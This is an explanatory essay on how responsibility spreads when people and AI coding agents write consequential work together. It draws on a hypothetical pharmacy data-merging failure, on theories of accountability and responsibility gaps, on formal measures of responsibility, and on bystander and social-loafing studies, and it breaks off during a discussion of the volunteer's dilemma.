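# Who is responsible when people and AI systems write consequential work together

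## What does it mean for responsibility to be diffused in work written by people and AI?

Responsibility is diffused when, as more contributors share a task, each person feels less responsible for it or outsiders find it harder to assign responsibility. The idea originally concerned groups of people, such as bystanders, committees and large organisations. It now also applies to work that people write with AI systems, such as a court filing that a language model drafts and a lawyer signs, a scientific report, or a change to a hospital's software. Diffusion is easiest to study in software, because programmers' tools record who submitted, reviewed and accepted each change and when, and few other trades keep such detailed records.

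### One change, from goal to failure

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells medicine by post has a database full of duplicate records because many patients registered twice, and they now get every reminder twice. A manager sets a goal of halving the duplicates before the end of the quarter. An engineer turns the goal into written instructions for a job that runs every night, finds records with the same name and date of birth, and joins each pair into one record with the more recent address. She then gives the instructions to a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task, edits a codebase, runs tests and submits the result.

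*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The program around the model sends it the task. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete. A developer can confirm each sensitive step, or set the program to accept them all and do other work in the meantime. The engineer chooses to accept them all automatically. Forty minutes later the agent has written the job and a set of tests, and the tests pass. They cover the duplicates that the instructions describe, but not the case of two different patients who share a name and a birthday.

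The company's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the shared version unchanged. It saves its work there in commits, each of which carries an author's name, a date and a message. Many agents also add a line to the message naming the agent as co-author, though a setting can turn that line off. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the team reviews before merging it into the shared code. The pull request's page shows a description, the lines added and removed (the "diff"), the results of automatic tests and any comments. Review means examining that material and objecting where something looks wrong. An approval records that a reviewer's account has allowed the merge. Many teams set their repositories to block a merge until someone other than the submitter has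 approved it.

In the pharmacy case, a second coding agent reviews the code first. It flags a slow database query, the writing agent fixes it, and the reviewing agent reports no remaining problems. Next, a colleague of the engineer sees nine hundred changed lines, a row of passed tests and a clean report. He reads the description, scrolls through part of the diff and approves. The engineer merges the change. Some nights later, the job combines the records of two women with the same name and date of birth, and one woman's epilepsy medicine goes to the other's house. The woman who went without it ends up in hospital.

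Everyone in this chain did something that looks like their job. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, describes a similar invented failure, in which a model writes a division by zero, a developer approves it without paying close attention, and a student cannot enrol at a university. Saying "we co-created it" does not answer any of the three questions Camargo separates, each of which may have a different answer: who produced the faulty expression, who should have caught it, and who must now get the service working.

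### How much code arrives this way

In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing said that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). However, Montoro notes that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and gives no figure for how much of Claude's code goes into service without human changes. Anthropic is also an extreme case, since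 it sells the tool.

Robbes and colleagues searched public code from 128,018 projects on GitHub, a large site where programmers store and share code, for traces of coding agents: configuration files, and agents' names in commits and pull requests. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted a coding agent as of 21 February 2026, and a rerun in early April gave 26.46% to 32.89%. The same team's estimate for mid-October 2025, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15 to 19%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, put adoption at 71.83% to 76.15% among projects started after late August 2025. Adoption here means only that a project contains at least one trace, which can be a single configuration file.

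Each estimate is a range because agents can contribute without being named. In the April rerun, about 35% of the older projects whose files pointed to an agent had no commit that named one. Robbes and colleagues cannot tell whether the agents in those projects went unused or contributed unnamed. Their high estimate assumes that agents go unnamed at the same rate in projects without such files. Researchers looking for AI authorship on a very large scale therefore had to guess at part of it, and someone investigating a single failure may have to do the same.

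The pharmacy company at least kept a person between the agents and the shared code, but not every team does. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett note in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) that agents now open, revise and merge pull requests in their own workflows.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The word "responsibility" describes several relations between a person and an event. The chapter *Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to illustrate four senses of the word. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) separates six and uses them to locate common sources of dispute. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to cases that involve AI systems. Five senses are enough to analyze the pharmacy case.

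*Causing the outcome.* To be responsible in this sense, a contributor need only be a cause of the outcome, not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The mix-up needed the matching rule in the instructions, the code that applied it, the approval that the repository's settings required, and two patients with the same name and birthday. If any of these were missing, the rest would not suffice, so the engineer, the writing agent and the colleague were all causes. It is less clear whether the reviewing agent's clean report was a cause, because that depends on whether the colleague relied on it.

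In one sense, responsibility is a duty that comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. Plan-driven software projects used to record such duties in responsibility assignment matrices. These grids, mentioned in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026), separate primary responsibility for a result from carrying out the work, supporting it and reviewing it. In the pharmacy case, one agent carries out the work and another does part of the review, but nobody has written down who holds primary responsibility for the result.

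Porter and colleagues split roles further, into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They argue that an AI system can have only tasks, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. When the colleague reads less because an agent has already reviewed the change, the agent has taken on part of the task, but the duty is still his. That duty may not be reasonable. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A request that says only "Please review", sent with nine hundred lines on a busy afternoon, does poorly on at least two of these criteria.

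A person is *answerable* if others can call on them to explain what they did. The engineer may have to explain the matching rule at length and still receive no blame.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for deserving blame, control and knowledge. Someone who could not have acted differently, or could not have been expected to know the danger, may have caused a harm without deserving blame for it. The colleague had control because he could have withheld approval. Whether he should have known the danger is debatable, since he could have read the rule in the diff, but the danger came from a fact about the database. A similar argument could be made about the engineer, and a weaker one about the manager, who set a deadline but never saw the rule.

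Responsibility can mean owing compensation. The injured patient may not need to find a blameworthy individual to get it. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as capable of having legal duties and being liable, because institutions are legal persons. Depending on the law, the company could owe her money even if an inquiry cleared all its employees.

### Accountability as a relation to a forum

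Being answerable takes two parties. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of how to judge European Union institutions, defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an organisation. A forum might be a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office.

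Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor tells the forum about the conduct, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgment. In the pharmacy case, the engineer would give the company's incident inquiry her instructions and the pull request. The inquiry would ask why she thought a name and a birthday were enough to identify a patient, then decide whether her reasons were good enough. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, get results without the power to punish anyone.

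Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since publishing information does not by itself bring scrutiny from any particular forum. If the pharmacy company posted its whole repository online but no one had standing to question the engineer about it, she would be no more accountable than before.

A coding agent is not an accountable actor by these criteria either. It can generate an explanation of its code on request, but it has no obligation to justify itself and no job or reputation to lose. An inquiry has to question the people who instructed the agent, checked its work, sold it or deployed it.

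In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An engineer who calls the patient unprompted and admits the mistake shows the virtue. The mechanism exists if someone can require a less scrupulous engineer to explain herself. A conscientious team may have no such mechanism, and people may feel responsible for very little even when their organisation holds elaborate inquiries.

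### Three separate effects

Someone who claims that AI diffuses responsibility may mean that contributors do less or feel less responsible because others share the task. They may instead mean that outsiders, such as a court or the patient's family, cannot work out who should answer for the harm, or that nobody can tell from the log who made the decision that mattered. People often confuse these claims, but small changes to the pharmacy case show how they differ.

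Suppose the company has named the colleague as the person who answers for patient records, and its log holds every instruction, test and comment. He still skims the change because an agent has already reviewed it. Everybody knows whom to question and can confirm it in the log, but he hasn't properly checked the change. He may not even feel less responsible, since people can sincerely feel responsible for a piece of work and still read it badly.

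Now suppose that everyone worked hard and the log is complete. The engineer asked the database team whether a name and a birthday identified a patient, and the team searched thoroughly and confirmed that they did. A week later the company bought a competitor, and other staff added its customers to the database in a separate project. The inquiry can establish every fact and still find no individual who fell short. Philosophers call a version of this the problem of many hands. Camargo notes that questions about each participant's duties and control remain even when the record is complete. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to it and evidence that connects the two. In this case the investigator has plenty of contributions and evidence but can't find a duty that anyone breached.

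In a third version, the colleague spends a whole morning on the change, spots the weakness in the matching rule and calls the manager, who tells him to go ahead. Company policy makes the manager responsible for such decisions, and she acknowledges this immediately after the accident. The colleague has reviewed the change carefully and the right person has accepted responsibility, but the record is incomplete. The pull request contains an approval under the colleague's name and doesn't mention the call. It doesn't mention an agent either, because the engineer had switched off the co-author line. An investigator who had only the log would have wrongly blamed the colleague. If the manager had kept quiet, the gap in the record would also have led to a failure to assign responsibility.

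The effects can reinforce one another in this way, but evidence for one is not evidence for the rest, and a remedy can easily address the wrong one. A fuller log would have helped with the telephone call, but it would not have made the colleague in the first version read the diff.

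## Why can many contributors cause a harm for which no one seems responsible?

The problem of many hands got its name from a study of government. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the results. Better evidence would not always help, because the difficulty exists "even in principle" (Thompson, 2004, *The Problem of Many Hands*).

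People usually hold the person at the top responsible for everything that happens below, or they hold the whole organisation responsible. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have had no way to prevent the harm. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

### Thompson's defence of personal responsibility

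Thompson's alternative is to keep asking what each individual did. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) restates the argument for organisations in general. People are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying this test is mostly a matter of deciding which excuses to accept.

One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is often true in organisations, where one employee can easily replace another. In the pharmacy case, the colleague who skimmed the nine hundred lines could say that anyone else on the team would have approved them too. But if the excuse clears him, it also clears each of his teammates, and no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would have depended on it in the absence of any other act sufficient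 to produce that harm.

Ignorance excuses people only if they did not choose it and were not negligent. It does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly, even if she did not foresee the particular mistake. On this test, the pharmacy's manager is not excused merely because she never saw the matching rule.

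Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean they disliked all their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for his choice, but anyone who judges him has to say which alternatives he had.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Even if no one can be found responsible for the environmental damage from an oil spill, it may be possible to find who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, an inquiry that asks who was responsible for "poor data handling" at the pharmacy will get nowhere. It could do better by asking who released a job that merges patient records without a test for two patients who share a name and a birthday.

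Under Thompson's tests, one person can be more responsible than another, but the tests do not divide the harm into shares. Thompson accepts that individual faults sometimes do not add up to the whole harm. The damage from an oil spill or a banking crisis can exceed what the people involved could reasonably answer for, even together. In the version of the pharmacy case where the company bought a competitor, no individual was at fault.

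For such cases, Thompson focuses on the design of the organisation rather than the outcome. Nobody at the pharmacy had the job of checking whether one project had undermined an assumption behind another. The company could give someone that job, and if the same thing happened again, it would know whom to hold responsible. This overseer must be independent enough to resist pressure and close enough to the organisation to know how it works, and these requirements conflict. Thompson admits that it is ironic to remedy the problem of too many hands by adding more, though the new ones would have more precisely defined duties.

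Individual fault still matters when an inquiry examines the design. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks that choice was understandable but had a serious drawback, because an inquiry has to separate individual errors from structural defects before it can fix either.

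### Four barriers in computing

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. She named four barriers to holding people accountable for harm caused by software: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed each barrier.

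Software involves many contributors at several levels. No one person controls a company's development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, the finished program depends on other people's programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, define the task, train the model, compare versions and monitor the one they release. Many developers also build on a model that another company has already trained, and that model had many contributors of its own. The pharmacy's coding agent probably had contributors at many of these stages too. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think tracing a harm through these stages is a technical challenge that people can meet.

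Calling a mistake a "bug" can make it seem unavoidable. Nissenbaum observed that programmers described bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", for which nobody in particular was to blame. Once a tool can easily find a certain kind of error, leaving that error in looks negligent. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because its methods are statistical and even a good model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the errors they expected. If accuracy later drops, they can call the drop a bug and avoid asking whether they tested the system badly.

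Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues add that mathematics can serve as a scapegoat. Developers may point out that the system stayed within its guaranteed error rate, even though people decided that the rate was acceptable. They may also blame chance, since just reordering the training examples can change how well a model detects tumours.

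Ownership without liability is a more deliberate arrangement, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. They can also cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine a system, or say that the user misused it. For many of these harms, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a company pays compensation even if nobody proves that it was at fault. This moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame.

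Engineers and companies can weaken these barriers if they want to. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that many researchers treated discriminatory predictions as a fault and developed methods to reduce them, instead of dismissing them as an unavoidable property of machine learning.

### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, no one seems responsible because several people each did a little. A machine might also cause a harm through a step that no person took. Matthias discusses this case in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

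Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating instructions, which for a candle are just common knowledge, mark the boundary between the two cases because they describe how the product will behave and so give the user control over it.

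Machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's operator did not choose it. Engineers cannot remove all such errors in advance because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that holding someone responsible anyway would be unjust.

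In the original pharmacy case, the engineer wrote the matching rule herself and the agent only turned it into code, so the case is not an example of this. Suppose instead that she had asked the agent only to "remove duplicate patients", and the agent had chosen to match patients by name and date of birth. Then no person would have chosen the rule that caused the mix-up.

Camargo draws on Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who in 2021 divided the responsibility gap into four kinds. A culpability gap exists if nobody can fairly be blamed, the case that concerned Matthias. A moral accountability gap exists if nobody can explain to the people affected why the system acted as it did. A public accountability gap exists if a public body cannot account to citizens for what its systems do, which could happen if the pharmacy belonged to a national health service. An active responsibility gap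 opens earlier, when the people who build and run a system do not recognise or take up their duty to prevent harm. The pharmacy could close one gap and leave another open. For instance, the engineer might accept blame for a vague instruction and still be unable to tell the patient why the agent chose that rule.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, and Maximilian Kiener argues that there may be too many responsible parties. Matthias himself gives these sceptics some support when he allows in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without properly advertising its dangers. This would be responsibility for the sale rather than for what the elevator did, but it would still belong to someone who had control over the sale.

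If responsibility is attached to acts of this kind, many parties in the revised pharmacy case could be responsible. The engineer gave a vague instruction, the colleague approved a rule he could have read, the manager set the deadline, and the company let software merge patient records after a single human review. The agent's supplier may also belong on the list, depending on what it told its customers. The patient's family may find this no easier to deal with than a case where nobody is responsible, since each party can point to the others. But when nobody is responsible, someone has to take on the burden or society has to share it, whereas when too many parties are, the task is to decide who answers for what.

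In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) reject the idea of leaving gaps in responsibility alone, partly because unclear responsibilities can expose people to unfair blame, and partly because an organisation that does not clarify them will find it harder to learn from its mistakes. They also report an opposing argument by the philosopher Munch that such gaps might be welcome because they spare individuals unfair blame, and because handing a decision to AI can relieve people of the burden of making it.

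### When someone chose to delegate

The engineer chose to give the agent the task, to leave the matching rule open and to accept every step automatically. The question is how much of the responsibility gap remains after accounting for those choices.

Matthias's point about prediction holds here, since the engineer could not have known which rule the agent would choose. But under Thompson's test, her ignorance does not excuse her if she should have expected mistakes of this kind, and an engineer who leaves an agent to decide when two patients are the same person should expect it to get some of them wrong. She may therefore be responsible for delegating the decision in this way, even if she is not responsible for the rule in the way she would be if she had written it.

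The stronger claim, that nobody had enough control, depends on Matthias's explicit condition that no human expert can supervise the machine. His examples include a cancer-detection system for rural areas without a senior pathologist, and sixteen elevators that respond faster than an operator could. A pull request is different because a person can read the code before it takes effect. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older programs, which people can inspect and correct line by line. People can inspect and correct agent-written code in the same way, even if the model that wrote it is opaque.

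Matthias also says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, and a company whose agents produce far more code than its staff can read may well make that argument. This argument is weaker than the one from physical impossibility, because somebody decided how much code to produce and how many reviewers to employ. It may excuse the colleague who had ten minutes to review the code, but then the question is whether the person who set that limit is responsible.

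The choice to delegate does not always identify someone to blame. The engineer might have delegated carefully, with tests and a competent review, and met an error that nobody could reasonably have expected. She would not then deserve blame merely because she chose to delegate. She might also have had no real choice, because the company required everyone to use the agent. Blaming her or the reviewer in that case would make that person what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Formal permission to refuse gives a person little control unless they also have the authority to stop a release and the capacity to read what is in it.

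Explanation also remains difficult, because she can explain why she used the agent but not necessarily why it chose that rule. The problem of many hands gets worse, since each delegation brings in people who built, sold, configured or approved the system. So the broad claim that delegation leaves nobody responsible is wrong in most cases like this one, but the narrower claims about unforeseeable errors, missing explanations and scattered contributions still stand.

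### A measure of dilution

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 computer science paper by Chockler and Halpern, defines responsibility in a way that shows when each person's share shrinks as contributors are added and when it does not. People often assume that it shrinks, so that ten reviewers each bear a tenth.

The definition starts from the ordinary test for a cause: without the act, would the outcome still have happened? In an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, this test finds no causes among the voters, because no single voter could have changed the result. Yet the votes plainly caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before this voter's act decided the outcome. If the smallest such number is *k*, the voter's degree of responsibility is

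1/(*k* + 1).

An act that is not a cause at all scores 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before one more switch could reverse the result. So *k* is 5, and each of the eleven voters scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have reversed it alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. The losing voters score 0 because they did not help cause the victory.

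These scores add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. In the 6–5 vote, six people are each fully responsible in this sense, which makes it a small formal example of responsibility in surplus.

The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose three people check a code change and all miss a defect. Any one of them could have stopped it without anything else being different, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. Adding a fourth checker with the same power, who also misses the defect, leaves every score at 1.

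Now suppose the repository accepts a change with one approval, and two reviewers approve it. Neither could have stopped the change alone. One reviewer's approval would have been decisive only if the other had withheld theirs, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. If the company raises the requirement to two approvals, each reviewer scores 1 for doing the same thing.

| Rule | What happened | *k* | Score of each person who helped cause the outcome |
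|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 11 votes | 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Majority of 11 votes | 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one of three checkers can stop the change | All three miss the defect | 0 | 1 |
| One approval is enough | Two people approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| One approval is enough | Five people approve | 4 | 1/5 |
| Two approvals are necessary | Two people approve | 0 | 1 |

If a change needs *m* approvals and receives *a* of them, each approver's responsibility score is 1/(*a* − *m* + 1). The score falls with each approval beyond the required number, whatever that number is. Dilution therefore depends on the approval rule as well as the number of approvers. A team that wants every approval to matter can ask for fewer optional approvals or make more of them compulsory.

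Responsibility also depends on timing. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle that one rock can break. If the rocks hit together, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's throw is not a cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0. Similarly, a reviewer who clicks "approve" after the code has gone into service did not help cause the failure, though the page may list that approval beside an earlier one.

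Responsibility scores also depend on what the person building the model treats as possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls a block of eight votes and another controls a smaller block. If the large block can split evenly, the second voter could decide the election and scores 1/2. The same is true if the first voter controls a thousand votes and the second only one. If blocks cannot split, that single vote could never matter. Two investigators who agree on everything that happened could therefore reach different scores because they disagree about whether a block could have split.

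Chockler and Halpern note a standard principle of American tort law that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If two children, Suzy and Billy, both broke a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

### Knowledge, duty and control

The score measures how close an act came to being decisive, regardless of what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

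Suppose the colleague, as reviewer, believed there was a 2% chance that the change would harm a patient. If his approval alone would release it, his degree of blame is 0.02. It falls to 0.01 if he knows that a second person will approve at the same moment and one approval is enough. Careless people would get little blame on this measure, since someone who never reads a diff may sincerely believe that it is safe. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may ask what a person should have known. If a careful reader of the matching rule would have put the risk at 50%, the colleague's degree of blame as sole approver rises to 0.5 on that standard.

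The calculation does not account for duty, though duty can affect the choice of whom to include. An engineer from another department could have opened the pull request and objected, but never looked at it. She also failed to stop the defect, so if the model includes her, she scores 1, the same as the assigned reviewer. Leaving her out seems right because she had no duty to look, but that reason comes from outside the formula.

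The score also leaves out control, except for whether someone could have acted differently. A checker with a free morning and a checker with ten minutes to read nine hundred lines both score 1 if either could have stopped the change. An automated reviewer that can block a merge would also score 1, even though, in Porter and colleagues' view, it can have tasks but no duties.

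## Do people try less when others share the task?

Chockler and Halpern calculate their scores with everyone's conduct held fixed, so the scores don't account for the chance that three checkers might read less carefully because they know about a fourth. Psychologists have tested for this drop in effort mostly by giving participants a simple task and varying how many others the participants believed were sharing it.

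### A staged seizure

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments while a man killed a young woman named Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police. Later research has questioned that account, but at the time commentators took it as proof that city life had made people callous. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested a different explanation, that witnesses failed to help because each knew others were watching too.

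In their experiment, a student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with other students about the problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. One voice mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. The real student could not find out what any other listener was doing. The researchers timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

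Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the fit before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The average times to report it were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the fit, but more than a third of those who believed four others were listening never did. These two groups had only 13 students each, so the percentages are rough.

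Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why the presence of others might have this effect. The pressure to act no longer falls on one person, any blame for not acting is shared, and each person may believe, often sensibly, that someone else has already gone for help. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, because all three become stronger as the number of listeners rises.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Those who believed others were listening said they had been aware of them but that this had not affected what they did, which the timings contradict. If a manager asked her engineers whether they read less carefully when someone else was also reviewing, their answers might be equally sincere and unreliable.

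What matters to the victim is whether anybody comes at all. If each of *n* listeners has the same probability *P* of reporting, independently of the rest, then the probability that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*.

Darley and Latané used this formula to build hypothetical groups from their data. Forty-five seconds into the fit, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and none from a group of five. By the end of the fit, the difference had disappeared. Putting 85%, 62% and 31% into the formula gives him an 84% to 86% chance of help with one, two or five listeners. Having more listeners almost exactly offset each one's reluctance, though help came later.

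### Separating effort from coordination

Reporting a seizure is a yes-or-no decision, but people who share a task can also take part and do less. Early in the twentieth century, a researcher named Ringelmann asked workers to pull on a rope as hard as they could. They averaged 63 kg alone, but groups of eight pulled 248 kg, about half the total of eight separate pulls. The workers may have tried less hard in a group, or pulled at slightly different moments and in different directions.

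Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated these explanations by measuring noise. They first had groups of six male students clap and cheer as loudly as they could, alone and in twos, fours and sixes. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure predicted from their solo performances, fours 51% and sixes 40%. This result had the same ambiguity as the rope-pulling result, since sound waves partly cancel one another and people do not all shout in the same direction at the same instant.

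In the second experiment, the students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or each other. On some trials, the researchers led one student to believe he was shouting with one other person or with five, when he was shouting alone. Poor coordination could not affect those trials, yet students shouted at only 82% of their solo level when they believed they had one partner, and at 74% when they believed they had five.

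In the same experiment, real pairs reached 66% of their potential and real groups of six reached 36%. By subtraction, reduced effort accounts for 18 of the 34 percentage points that pairs lost and 26 of the 64 that groups of six lost. Latané and colleagues called this part of the loss social loafing. Most of it appeared with the first partner, and adding four more partners increased it by only eight points.

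One of their preferred explanations is about incentives. When a group shouts together, no one can tell who contributed what, so members can't expect exact credit or blame. If the group's reward is split equally among *n* members, each gets back only 1/*n* of what his own effort earns. The students also knew that they would shout alone on other trials, and may have saved their voices for those trials, when they would be scored individually.

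Williams, Harkins and Latané tested this explanation two years later, in *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing* (1981). When students believed the equipment could measure each person's noise even in a group, they shouted about as hard in groups as they did alone. When they believed it could not identify their noise even on solo trials, they made less effort throughout. Apparently, they had worked hard alone because someone could tell how hard they were working.

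A repository makes only part of a reviewer's work identifiable in this way. In the pharmacy case, anyone at the company could see that the colleague had approved the change, but not that he had scrolled past most of it.

Shouting is very different from reviewing code, which rewards accuracy rather than brute effort. Latané and colleagues mention an earlier study that is closer to review, in which Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané (1977) had people evaluate poems and editorials. Those who believed they were among several unidentifiable evaluators reported putting less thought into the task than those who believed they alone were responsible. This evidence is self-reported, so it has the weakness that the seizure experiment exposed, although here people admitted to the effect.

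*Social Loafing*, a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, combined 78 experiments. On average, people made moderately less effort on collective tasks than on individual ones, by a little under half a standard deviation. This loafing shrank or vanished when someone could evaluate each person's contribution, when people found the task meaningful, or when they thought their own contribution was unique. Women loafed less than men, and participants in Asian countries loafed less than those in Western ones.

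People also loafed when they expected their co-workers to do well, but not when they expected them to do badly. Karau and Williams explain this by saying that people work harder on a shared task the more they expect their effort to affect a result they value. This is a problem for code review, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the other reviewer also has good reason to think that his own reading will change little.

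### Fights in the street

Later evidence on bystanders was more mixed. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others made individuals less likely to help, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. However, the effect was weaker when people perceived the emergency as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. In a fight, other bystanders can also help to hold someone back.

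An earlier experiment by Fischer's team, reported in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, shows how large the difference can be. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who were with another person. When he was large and strong, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who were with another person went to help.

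Laboratory emergencies are mild for ethical reasons, and the other bystanders are often actors told to do nothing. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues instead watched surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. They counted a bystander as intervening if he or she tried to calm the conflict, for example by making a soothing gesture, pulling an aggressor away or helping someone who was hurt. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

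These figures are consistent with the seizure experiment, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped. They say they did not test whether each individual was less likely to help when others were present. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders and fewer than four interveners, so most people present did not intervene, but the victim usually got help anyway. The cameras covered city-centre nightlife districts, and the study defined intervening broadly, although the silent footage could not capture help given only by speaking.

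The question is whether shared work is more like the street or the intercom. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), several of the same researchers describe a second analysis of footage from the three cities. Bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene once the people in conflict showed aggression than before, but no more likely as the aggression grew worse. The researchers conclude that the shift from no danger to danger is what matters.

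Reviewers rarely get such a signal. The pharmacy's matching rule looked like ordinary code, and the colleague would have had to find the problem before he could react to it. In this respect he was worse off than the students at the intercom, who heard someone ask for help. But unlike them, he had been assigned to look, and none of these studies measured how much difference that makes.

### The volunteer's dilemma

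People can fail to act even if they all care about the result, understand the situation and reason correctly about it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) set out a simple game in which this happens and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described.

Each of *n* people decides whether to act, without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who acts gives up *c*. Everyone receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*, if at least one person acts, and nothing otherwise. For example, several engineers might be sent the same pull request. Each would rather spend an hour reading it than let a serious defect through, but would prefer that someone else read it.

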